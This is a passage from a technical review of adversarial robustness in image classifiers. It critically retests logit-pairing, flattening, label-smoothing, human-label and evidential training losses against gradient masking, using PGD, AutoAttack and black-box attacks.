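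The main result for adversarial logit pairing was on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. At ε = 16/255, the model kept 27.9% accuracy under white-box attacks that tried to make it choose a particular wrong class. A model trained with adversarial training alone kept 3.9%. The attacks took at most ten steps.

Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced its accuracy. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that their published figures, including the 27.9%, came from other models, which they had not released.

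Mosbach and colleagues tested all three penalties. They trained their own models for the two methods that take little compute, and they varied the PGD step size and the number of steps and random starts. The strongest attack used 200 steps with 10,000 random starts on MNIST, and 400 steps with 100 random starts on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 limit is twice the usual one, which is why even adversarial training scores poorly there.

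| Training | MNIST, default PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, default PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing was 11 points more accurate than adversarial training under the default attack but less accurate under the strongest. On MNIST, using more and larger attack steps reduced the squeezed model's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and the rest of the drop came from extra starting points.

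When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found that the penalties had made it bumpy, with many local peaks where a gradient attack can get stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. Saturated probabilities can't explain these failures, since squeezing keeps the logits small.

Adversarial logit pairing kept part of its advantage, but it is also the only one of the three methods that generates adversarial examples during training. Adding it to full adversarial training did not reliably help. When Mosbach and colleagues did so, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 88.0% to 85.7% on MNIST. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it rose by 0.2 points, while clean accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Later work still uses a form of logit pairing in adversarial training. In *Parameter Interpolation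 Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) match only the relative sizes of the logits, because they found that matching the exact values lowers clean accuracy.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing closely resemble the negative signals in this field. Both penalize a network's outputs for unaltered images, which takes little compute, and both scored well against the standard attack of the time. This is a good reason to distrust any similar gain measured only with PGD at default settings.

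### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A one-step attack fools the model more often than a many-step attack does.
- A black-box attack fools it more often than a white-box attack does, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with no limit on the pixel changes still fails on some images.
- Random changes within the limit find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points.
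- A much larger perturbation limit doesn't make the attack much more successful.

The third sign is often the easiest to check, because a limit of half the full range lets an attack turn any image uniformly grey. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) noticed that one defence, an ensemble of many classifiers, had reported nearly 40% accuracy at that limit. They concluded that its gradients had to be misleading the attack.

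A masked model doesn't always show all of these signs. The network that Ma and colleagues trained with label smoothing alone had a true robust accuracy of zero, yet it scored higher under FGSM (48.1%) than under PGD (10.9%), as expected of a model without masking.

### Adaptive attacks

By 2020 researchers were testing nearly all new defences with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen they examined. They found that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, and most were ordinary gradient descent on a better-chosen loss.

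One of the thirteen defenses changed only the training loss. It assigns each class a fixed point in the network's feature space and trains the network to place each image near the point for its class. The classifier picks the class with the nearest point. The original PGD attack on this defense used the negative distances as logits and applied softmax and cross-entropy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, so the probabilities were saturated at almost exactly 1 and 0.

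Dividing the logits by a constant strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped softmax and cross-entropy from the attack. Their final version moves the image's features directly towards the point for one wrong class, then tries the other wrong classes in turn. It lowered accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). They advise anyone who changes the training loss to study the attack's loss just as carefully.

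### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and results from different papers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. This version of PGD begins with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
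2. Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin, aimed at nine wrong classes one after another.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a chosen wrong class.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and uses only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The rescaled margin, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

DLR = −(zₜ − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

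where the maximum covers the wrong classes and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the chicken it is −1.2 / (2.2 − 0.3), or −0.63, and it stays at −0.63 after multiplying every logit by 100. The division therefore removes the problem of scale. AutoAttack's targeted version puts a chosen rival in place of the highest wrong class, with a slightly different divisor, so it also avoids averaging over rivals.

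Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that don't use randomness. For all but one, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. The worst single failure came from the attack using cross-entropy, which left one CIFAR-10 model with 89.5% accuracy, while the attack using the rescaled margin reduced that model's accuracy to zero.

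AutoAttack is still the usual standard, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. But it is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can defeat all of them for reasons an adaptive attacker would notice. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adaptive attacks still break new defences, while adversarial training has held up.

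### What black-box and transfer attacks can reveal

A black-box attack that uses only scores can expose gradient masking because it doesn't use the gradient. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 35.8% on the model that kept 89.5% against the cross-entropy attack. The second warning sign is that an attacker with less knowledge of the model did far better. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this comparison, with a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results.

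We can conclude much less from a black-box attack that fails. Square Attack left another CIFAR-10 model at 71.4% accuracy, while the attack on the rescaled margin reduced it to 0.5%. Mosbach and colleagues found that a single run of an attack that estimates gradients from queries left the squeezed MNIST model at 54.1% accuracy, while PGD with many restarts reduced it to 5.0%. Bumps in the loss can trap an attack that uses estimated gradients as easily as one that uses exact gradients.

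Transfer attacks are weaker still. They depend on how closely the substitute model resembles the target, and a separately trained copy with the same design can differ considerably inside. Tramèr and colleagues say the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. One defence in their study was designed to make its gradients useless, and the evidence for its robustness came from transfer attacks. Its adversarially trained version had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image, which smoothed out the jumps, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

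### Current CIFAR-10 figures and a 2026 example

The best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, according to the RobustBench leaderboard. The model, a very large network trained adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images, has 93.68% accuracy on clean images. A different model has the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's list of 98 models, 75.28%. It filters small variations out of its internal activations, and an attack adapted to that filter lowers the figure to 73.10%. The average AutoAttack score in the list is 53.44%.

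The best comparison for a small network is an adversarially trained network of the same design, since comparing it with the record would be unfair. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides one for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. The paper's own method uses no adversarial training. During training, it blurs random noise over the pixels that contribute most to a measure of how closely the image lines up with its loss gradient. It does this only for images that the network misclassifies or classifies with very low confidence. A second version adds two terms to the loss. One penalises the variance of the logits, which closely resembles logit squeezing.

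In the table, TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's outputs for an image and for its adversarial version. All attacks use ε = 8/255.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, rescaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
| Pixel masking | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
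| Pixel masking and logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |
| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |

With pixel masking alone, the network would rank first on the leaderboard if judged by two of the attacks, but the third fools it almost every time. Adding the logit penalty fixes most of that failure but creates a gap between two attacks that both maximise cross-entropy. Accuracy is 62.71% under PGD and 36.92% under the first version of Auto-PGD. Because the loss is the same, the gap must come from how the two attacks search, as it did with logit squeezing. The scores for TRADES differ by less than two points.

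Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as demonstrations and make no claim about the full AutoAttack, which they did not run. They note that the trained network receives unaltered images and contains no mechanism for hiding gradients. But training alone can mask gradients, as it did with label smoothing.

They compare the 43.29% with the 42.27% for TRADES and call the two close. It is fairer to compare the lowest score in each row, and there TRADES leads by 42.27% to 36.92%. Different attacks may also succeed on different images, so the network's accuracy against all three together could be lower than 36.92%. However, the method's clean accuracy is 13 points higher than that of TRADES, and training takes less than a third of the time. Some of its robustness may well be real, since networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none under any of the three attacks, but the 62.71% figure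 does not measure how much.

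## Reshaping the probabilities of the wrong classes

Suppose a four-class network gives an image's true class a probability of 0.7. It could split the other 0.3 unevenly, as 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, or evenly, as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Cross-entropy is about 0.36 in both cases, but the margin between the true class's logit and the largest wrong one differs. The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin is log(0.7/0.28) ≈ 0.92 with the uneven split and log(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.95 with the even one.

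Some training losses favour spreading the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, on the theory that a classifier generalises better and is harder to fool when no single wrong class has a high probability. These losses can also misdirect attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient, because that gradient averages over the wrong classes when their probabilities are equal. Some researchers instead train networks on how often people confuse one class with another, so that the networks give some wrong classes more probability than others.

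### Complement Objective Training

Chen and colleagues measure how even the split is with complement entropy. For an image with true class t, it is

H = −Σⱼ wⱼ log wⱼ, with wⱼ = pⱼ / (1 − pₜ)

where the sum covers the wrong classes. Each wⱼ is a wrong class's share of the probability that the true class leaves over. With K classes, H reaches its maximum of log(K − 1) when all the shares are equal. In the example, the uneven split has shares of 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03 and an entropy of 0.29, while the even split has an entropy of log 3, or 1.10.

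Their method, Complement Objective Training (COT), updates the network twice for every batch of images:

1. Compute the cross-entropy and take an ordinary gradient step to lower it.
2. Compute the average complement entropy, divide it by K − 1, and take a step to raise it.

The extra pass through the network makes training about 1.6 times longer. Chen and colleagues added the division by K − 1 to avoid retuning the learning rate for each dataset. The division also makes the second step much weaker when there are many classes. The highest possible value after dividing is 0.24 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand.

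The true class's logit cancels out of the shares, since each wⱼ is just a softmax over the wrong classes. The complement entropy therefore has no gradient with respect to that logit. For a wrong class, the gradient is

∂H/∂zⱼ = −wⱼ (log wⱼ + H)

With the uneven split, this is −0.21 for the strong rival and +0.10 for each weak one. A step that raises H lowers the strong rival's logit and raises the two weak rivals' logits by a combined amount equal to that drop.

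This push doesn't fade as the network becomes confident. Suppose the true class reaches 0.99 and the wrong classes keep the same shares of what remains. The cross-entropy gradient on the strong rival is then only 0.009, while the complement gradient is still 0.21, or 0.07 after dividing by K − 1. COT can therefore keep changing the network after ordinary training has almost stopped.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for five network designs. The clean figures for COT are means of five runs. The last column gives the COT network's accuracy on adversarial examples that Chen and colleagues made using the ordinarily trained network.

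| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, COT | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, COT, white-box | FGSM, COT, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 92.44% | 93.01% | 37.77% | 47.28% | 45.04% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 94.54% | 94.92% | 34.40% | 43.83% | 40.61% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 94.80% | 95.31% | 29.76% | 38.45% | 34.17% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.60% | 95.66% | 40.61% | 44.47% | 42.67% |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 95.28% | 95.33% | 34.03% | 44.01% | 37.60% |

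The improvements on clean images are small but consistent. COT gained 0.7 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-100, 0.2 to 0.9 on Tiny ImageNet, and 0.3 on full ImageNet, where the baseline came from another paper. It also helped a little outside vision, for example by reducing the error rate on short spoken commands from 6.06% to 4.50%.

The evidence on adversarial examples is weaker. COT raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points under FGSM with a large perturbation limit of 0.1, but ordinary and COT networks did not face the same attack. Chen and colleagues attacked ordinary networks using the gradient of cross-entropy, and added the gradient of the complement objective when attacking COT networks. They suggest that the added gradient may "push away" the cross-entropy gradient, in which case part of the gain comes from a weaker attack.

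The transfer results suggest the same thing. For all five designs, adversarial examples made on a different network fooled the COT network more often than those made with full access to it, which is a common sign of gradient masking.

Chen and colleagues also ran a ten-step attack, but only as a transfer attack. It reduced the COT networks to between 14% and 19% accuracy, at most 3.6 points above the ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues left multi-step white-box attacks to future work.

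### Guided Complement Entropy

Much the same group soon ran those attacks, and found that COT gave little protection. In the same paper, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, suggested that COT's two objectives compete with each other and replaced them with a single loss. For one image, guided complement entropy (GCE) is

L = −pₜ^α · H / log(K − 1)

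The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward the network for concentrating the wrong classes' probability in one of them. But in the accompanying text, the normalised entropy factor ranges from 0 to −1, which matches the sign used above.

Dividing by log(K − 1) gives the factor the same range for any number of classes, so the same learning schedule works on different datasets. Without the "guiding factor" pₜ^α, a three-class network could give the true class no probability, split all of it evenly between the two wrong classes, and still reach the lowest possible loss. With it, the loss for an even split is −pₜ^α, which is lowest when the true class has all the probability. The guiding factor also makes evenness matter less while pₜ is small and more as pₜ grows.

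The exponent α controls how quickly that happens. At α = 1, the loss for an even split falls at a constant rate as pₜ rises. At α = 1/3, it has fallen through 46% of its range when pₜ is 0.1 and 79% when pₜ is 0.5, so the slope near the end is shallow. Chen and colleagues argue for a value of α that gives a curve between a constant slope and a very steep initial drop.

The choice of α strongly affected accuracy. On CIFAR-100, α = 1/2 raised the error rate from 31.9% with cross-entropy to 40.6%, while 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 all lowered it slightly. On CIFAR-10, the error rate fell from 7.99% to 7.18% with α = 1/3 and to 6.91% with α = 1/5. The robustness tests used α = 1/3. With this value, the example with pₜ = 0.7 has a loss of −0.24 for the uneven split and −0.89 for the even one, so GCE strongly favours the even split, which has the larger margin.

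Chen and colleagues ran six white-box attacks. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used:

- the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD but starts from the original image;
- the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps;
- a saliency-map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a limited number of pixels;
- the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes a wrong class's logit the highest.

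The gradient attacks in the table had a perturbation limit of 0.2 on MNIST and 0.04 (about 10/255) on CIFAR-10. None of the networks used adversarial training.

| Attack | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, COT | MNIST, GCE | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, COT | CIFAR-10, GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.9% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 14.8% | 33.6% | 41.2% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 2.2% | 4.4% | 34.5% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
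| PGD, 40 steps | 1.6% | Not reported | 9.6% | 0.0% | Not reported | 5.9% |
| MIM, 40 steps | 2.3% | 4.3% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| JSMA | 1.5% | 11.1% | 26.2% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 18.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

GCE has the highest accuracy in every row, but most of its advantage depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy falls from 41.2% under FGSM to 5.9% under PGD and 0.8% under Carlini–Wagner. COT's accuracy falls to zero under two of the attacks.

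Two of MIM's results on CIFAR-10 are also warning signs that gradient masking weakened some of the attacks. Raising the limit fivefold, to 0.2, lowered GCE's accuracy under MIM only from 15.4% to 12.7%. At 0.2, MIM did less damage than a single FGSM step, which left 11.8%, and PGD, which left 1.7%.

The Carlini–Wagner result on MNIST is suspicious for another reason. The attack penalises large changes but sets no fixed limit on their size, so it should eventually succeed on every image. The 25.6% accuracy more likely means that the search failed on about a quarter of the images than that those images had no adversarial examples.

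Chen and colleagues reported results only for PGD attacks on the two larger datasets. At a perturbation limit of 0.04, GCE had 2.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 9.5% on Tiny ImageNet, while cross-entropy had nearly zero accuracy on both.

They then combined GCE with adversarial training, using cross-entropy to generate the adversarial examples and GCE to update the network.

| PGD attack on adversarially trained networks | Cross-entropy | GCE |
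|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% |

The largest difference from this combination is 0.23 points. The abstract calls the gain "noticeable", but the comparison has no repeated runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

### A larger margin can come with a steeper slope

An attacker has to change the pixels enough to close the margin. How large a change that takes depends on the size of the margin and on how fast it shrinks as the pixels change. If the logits are roughly linear near the image, the smallest limit at which wrong class j can overtake the true class is

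εⱼ ≈ (zₜ − zⱼ) / ‖∇ₓzₜ − ∇ₓzⱼ‖₁

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the logit gap's pixel gradients. It measures how quickly the gap can change when an attacker changes every pixel a little.

If the steepness is 30 for the uneven split, the strong rival can overtake at a distance of about 0.92/30, or 0.03. If training makes the split even and the steepness stays at 30, the distance rises to 0.065. But if the steepness rises to 64, the distance is 0.03 again, and the classifier is no harder to fool. COT and GCE don't prevent this, because they depend only on the probabilities for the training images and not on how quickly those probabilities change near the images.

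Making the split even also brings the logits of the least likely classes closer to the true class's. In the uneven case, each of them is log(0.7/0.01), or 4.25, below the true class. In the even case, all three wrong classes are 1.95 below. The attacker needs to raise only one of them above the true class, so the even split could make the classifier easier to fool if the logit gap to a formerly unlikely class changes steeply with the input.

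The theory behind flattening has some support. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) raised the perturbation limit in small steps and recorded which class each newly successful attack produced. On CIFAR-10 it was mostly the class that had been second most probable on the clean image. Attacks therefore usually lead to the most probable wrong class, and lowering its probability is a sensible aim as long as the slopes are also limited.

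Li and colleagues proposed a loss that tries to do both. Its main part adds a charge for every wrong class whose probability is less than 0.995 below the true class's:

Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ + 0.995 − pₜ)

A second part penalises large gaps between the true logit and the highest wrong one. Li and colleagues argue that keeping this gap small also keeps its slope small. They reason that if an attack of size ε fails to close the gap, the gap has shrunk by less than its original size, so its average slope along that path is less than the original gap divided by ε.

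The argument is flawed because it assumes that the attack failed. A network can have a small gap but a steep slope, in which case the attack succeeds. Penalising the gap therefore limits the slope only for images on which the classifier is already robust. In practice the penalty resembles logit squeezing, which looked strong under a standard PGD attack but failed under a better one.

### Retests of the flattening losses

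Li and colleagues compared their loss with GCE. They copied the GCE figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 from the original paper, so those numbers are not an independent check. They also reported new GCE results on larger datasets, including under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

| Dataset and training loss | Clean images | PGD, limit 0.005 | PGD, limit 0.015 | SPSA, limit 0.015 |
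|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 40.2% | 11.4% | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100, GCE | 64.5% | 24.4% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues' loss | 67.7% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 22.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy | 38.2% | 11.3% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, GCE | 32.8% | 8.9% | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues' loss | 37.7% | 24.8% | 15.8% | 16.2% |

On Tiny ImageNet, GCE lost more than five points of clean accuracy and gained almost nothing under attack. Its 1.0% accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.015 is hard to reconcile with the 9.5% that Chen and colleagues reported at 0.04, where the attack should have been far more damaging. The two groups used different networks, so the original figure may still be correct, but evidently not every network gets the gain.

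The CIFAR-100 results look better for GCE, but the cross-entropy baseline was poorly trained, which makes an alternative look better by comparison. The baseline classified only 40.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 68.1% for the different network that Chen and colleagues trained.

Li and colleagues' own loss shows a clear sign of masking on CIFAR-100. At the same perturbation limit, a model trained with it kept 52.6% accuracy against PGD, which has full access to the gradients, but only 22.1% against SPSA, which doesn't. This result contradicts Li and colleagues' argument that their method doesn't rely on masking, which they based partly on tests on smaller datasets where black-box attacks did less damage than white-box attacks.

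On MNIST, their network's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 30.1% when a Carlini–Wagner attack ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 100.

They also combined GCE with adversarial training based on FGSM, which takes little compute, and got mixed results. Under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.3, GCE raised accuracy on MNIST from 3.2% to 26.8%, but on KMNIST, a similar dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, it reduced accuracy from 37.2% to 0.5%. Under SPSA, GCE did worse than cross-entropy on both datasets. Single-step adversarial training is unreliable in any case, but these results give no reason to expect a consistent benefit from GCE.

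Neither these comparisons nor the original papers report an AutoAttack result for COT or GCE. Ma and colleagues retested 17 defences with stronger attacks, but not COT or GCE. The most similar defence they tested was MMA, a form of adversarial training that aims to push the nearest decision boundary as far from each image as possible. They think this makes the boundaries with all the wrong classes about equally distant, so the network tends to give those classes equal probabilities. MMA scored 48.0% under PGD and 41.3% under their strongest set of attacks. COT and GCE even out the probabilities more directly, and without adversarial training to limit the damage, so a larger drop would not be surprising.

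### Label smoothing, with positive and negative weights

Label smoothing changes the target instead of adding an entropy term. If y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, the smoothed target with weight s is

y′ = (1 − s) · y + s / K

With three classes and s = 0.3, the target is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Like COT, this target encourages an even split among the wrong classes, but it also stops the true class's probability from approaching one.

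Researchers have disagreed about whether label smoothing makes networks robust. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that smoothing brings the pixel gradients of the different logits closer together. That would reduce the steepness in the formula for εⱼ, so the benefit could be real. But the paper limits its conclusion to "at least against gradient-based attack methods", which smoothing can mislead. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that attacks with larger steps, restarts and different starting points break smoothed networks, and that smoothing brings no "real robustness or stable robustness". Ma and colleagues' tests support this, since their ordinary network with label smoothing had zero accuracy under the best attack.

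The problem can also affect adversarial training. To demonstrate this, *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined FGSM training, large random starts and label smoothing to produce a network with masked gradients. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial training moderates the effect of smoothing. They attribute this to its use of images altered towards particular wrong classes, which works against an even split of probability among those classes.

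Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, tested smoothing with a negative weight. With three classes and s = −0.3, the target becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). This is not a set of probabilities, but the cross-entropy formula still works:

L = −1.2 log pₜ + 0.1 log p₂ + 0.1 log p₃

The last two terms lower the loss as the wrong classes' probabilities approach zero. Because the target still sums to one, the gradient with respect to the logits is p − y′. Even when the network gives the true class all the probability, this gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), so training keeps raising the true logit and lowering the others, and the loss has no minimum. In contrast, the gradient of the negative-label loss −log(1 − pₖ) approaches zero as pₖ does.

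Negative smoothing gives every wrong logit the same extra push downwards, whichever one is highest, so it is also not designed to split probability evenly among the wrong classes. It probably drives the logits far apart, which is a known way to make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

Struppek and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. They trained networks to recognise people's faces, then tried to reconstruct those faces from the networks. With s = −0.05, a separate classifier recognised the right person in 14.3% of the reconstructions, down from 94.3%. They introduced the negative weight gradually, because using it from the start could make training unstable. The negative weight reduced clean accuracy on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 people, from 94.9% to 91.5%.

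In an appendix, they tested the same networks on adversarial examples. They used FGSM, ten-step PGD and ten-step BIM, all with a limit of 8/255, and a black-box attack that changes a single pixel. Each attack had an untargeted version, which succeeds if the network no longer gives the right answer, and a targeted version, which succeeds only if the network gives a randomly chosen wrong class. Against ordinary networks, both versions of PGD succeeded on at least 99.9% of images. The table shows how often PGD succeeded after training with negative smoothing.

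| Network and dataset | Untargeted PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 13.9% | 98.5% |
| ResNeXt-50, FaceScrub | 11.4% | 99.6% |
| DenseNet-121, FaceScrub | 32.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 30.2% | 92.1% |
| ResNeXt-50, CelebA | 24.4% | 95.3% |
| DenseNet-121, CelebA | 68.5% | 67.5% |

Struppek and colleagues conclude from the low success rates of untargeted attacks that negative smoothing makes networks more robust. The targeted success rates rule this out for most of the networks. An attack that makes a network choose a particular wrong class also makes it give a wrong answer, so the targeted task can't be easier than the untargeted one. For the first network, targeted PGD found adversarial examples for 98.5% of the images. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.5%, although it appears to be about 86% in the untargeted test.

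Saturated probabilities would explain the gap, because they make untargeted PGD's gradient vanish. Targeted PGD instead lowers −log pₖ for a chosen class k. When pₜ is close to one, the gradient of this loss is close to +1 for the true logit and −1 for the target's logit. It doesn't vanish, and following it downhill reduces the difference between those two logits, as a margin attack would.

Some of the gain in the last row may be real, because the targeted attack on CelebA succeeded on 67.5% of images for DenseNet-121, down from 99.9% with ordinary training. Random restarts or a margin attack would be the obvious next test. None of the four attacks was adaptive. Struppek and colleagues tried six changes to their face-reconstruction attack to see whether it could get past negative smoothing, but didn't do the same for adversarial examples.

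### Keeping some wrong classes more plausible

Flattening treats every wrong class as equally wrong, even though a blurred photograph of a cat looks more like a dog than a truck. A classifier that reflects this may handle unfamiliar images better, so Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used people's disagreements as training labels in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. If 70% of people call a picture a cat and 28% call it a dog, those percentages become the target.

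The loss is cross-entropy with the human proportions q in place of a single true class:

L = −Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ

If people's answers for an image are split 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01 across four classes, a network that predicts those proportions has a loss of 0.70 against them. A network that predicts 0.7 for the first class and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 0.94. Training on human labels therefore favors the uneven prediction, whereas COT and GCE favor the even one. Ordinary cross-entropy gives both predictions the same loss.

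Peterson and colleagues trained eight network designs on the images that people had labelled, 9,000 at a time, and tested them on CIFAR-10's usual training images. Average accuracy was 84.5% with human labels and 83.5% with ordinary ones. The gain was larger on less familiar images. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on a test set whose "deer" class included ibexes and gazelles, for example. Networks trained on human labels were also much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right.

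Softer targets explain only part of the gain. In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks on different kinds of label, then measured cross-entropy on new photographs with ordinary labels. For the VGG network, it was 0.62 after fine-tuning on ordinary labels, 0.56 with mixup (blended images and labels), 0.51 with the average human answers for each class, and 0.49 with the human answers for each image.

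These fine-tuned networks were also more accurate under FGSM with a limit of 4 brightness steps out of 255. Average accuracy over the eight designs rose from 20.8% to 24.5%. Five designs improved, one stayed the same and two got worse. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%.

PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on ordinary labels and 1% for those trained on human labels. The cross-entropy loss rose more slowly for the networks trained on human labels, and Peterson and colleagues take this to mean that they require much more effort to attack. But once an attack has succeeded in making a network misclassify an image, a lower loss may only mean that the network is less confident in its wrong answer.

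Flattening and human labels change the probabilities of the wrong classes in opposite ways, yet both raised accuracy under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, both left little or no accuracy under the strongest attacks. A gain under FGSM is therefore poor evidence that either way of distributing probability among the wrong classes makes a classifier robust.

Their gains on clean images are more believable and need not conflict. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the images account for most of the human uncertainty. People almost all agree on the rest, so an even split across the wrong classes loses little information there. On the ambiguous images, an even split trains the network to consider a truck as plausible as a dog for the blurred cat.

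## Penalising evidence, channels and weights that support wrong classes

Flattening losses change how a network divides the probability not given to the true class. Other methods act on the source of a wrong class's support, which can be an explicit amount of evidence, the internal channels that raise the class's logit, or the weights that connect features to classes.

### Evidence and stated uncertainty

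Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so they don't show whether strong or weak evidence produced them. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the usual design. It replaces softmax with a function that never goes below zero, such as the exponential, and treats the result eₖ as the evidence for class k. Then

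αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ, pₖ = αₖ / S, ν = K / S

The values αₖ define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its average is the prediction pₖ, and it narrows as the evidence grows. The vacuity ν measures how little evidence there is, and equals 1 when there is none.

| Evidence for three classes | S | Probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 |
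| 8, 1, 0 | 12 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 89, 19, 9 | 120 | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.025 |

One common training loss is log S − log αₜ, which is cross-entropy applied to the average probabilities. If the first class is the true one, this loss is 0.29 for both of the last two rows, so it can't train the network to output one amount of evidence rather than the other. A second term does that by penalising evidence for wrong classes. The usual version resets the true class's α to 1 and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet distribution from a flat one. The penalty is 0.27 for the second row and 2.83 for the third.

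Pandey and colleagues attacked evidential networks with FGSM on CIFAR-100, varying the strength of the attack and the weight of the penalty. Accuracy fell as the attack got stronger. Without the penalty, vacuity stayed low, so the network output plenty of evidence even when its answers were wrong. With a heavier penalty, vacuity rose with the strength of the attack, but accuracy was lower.

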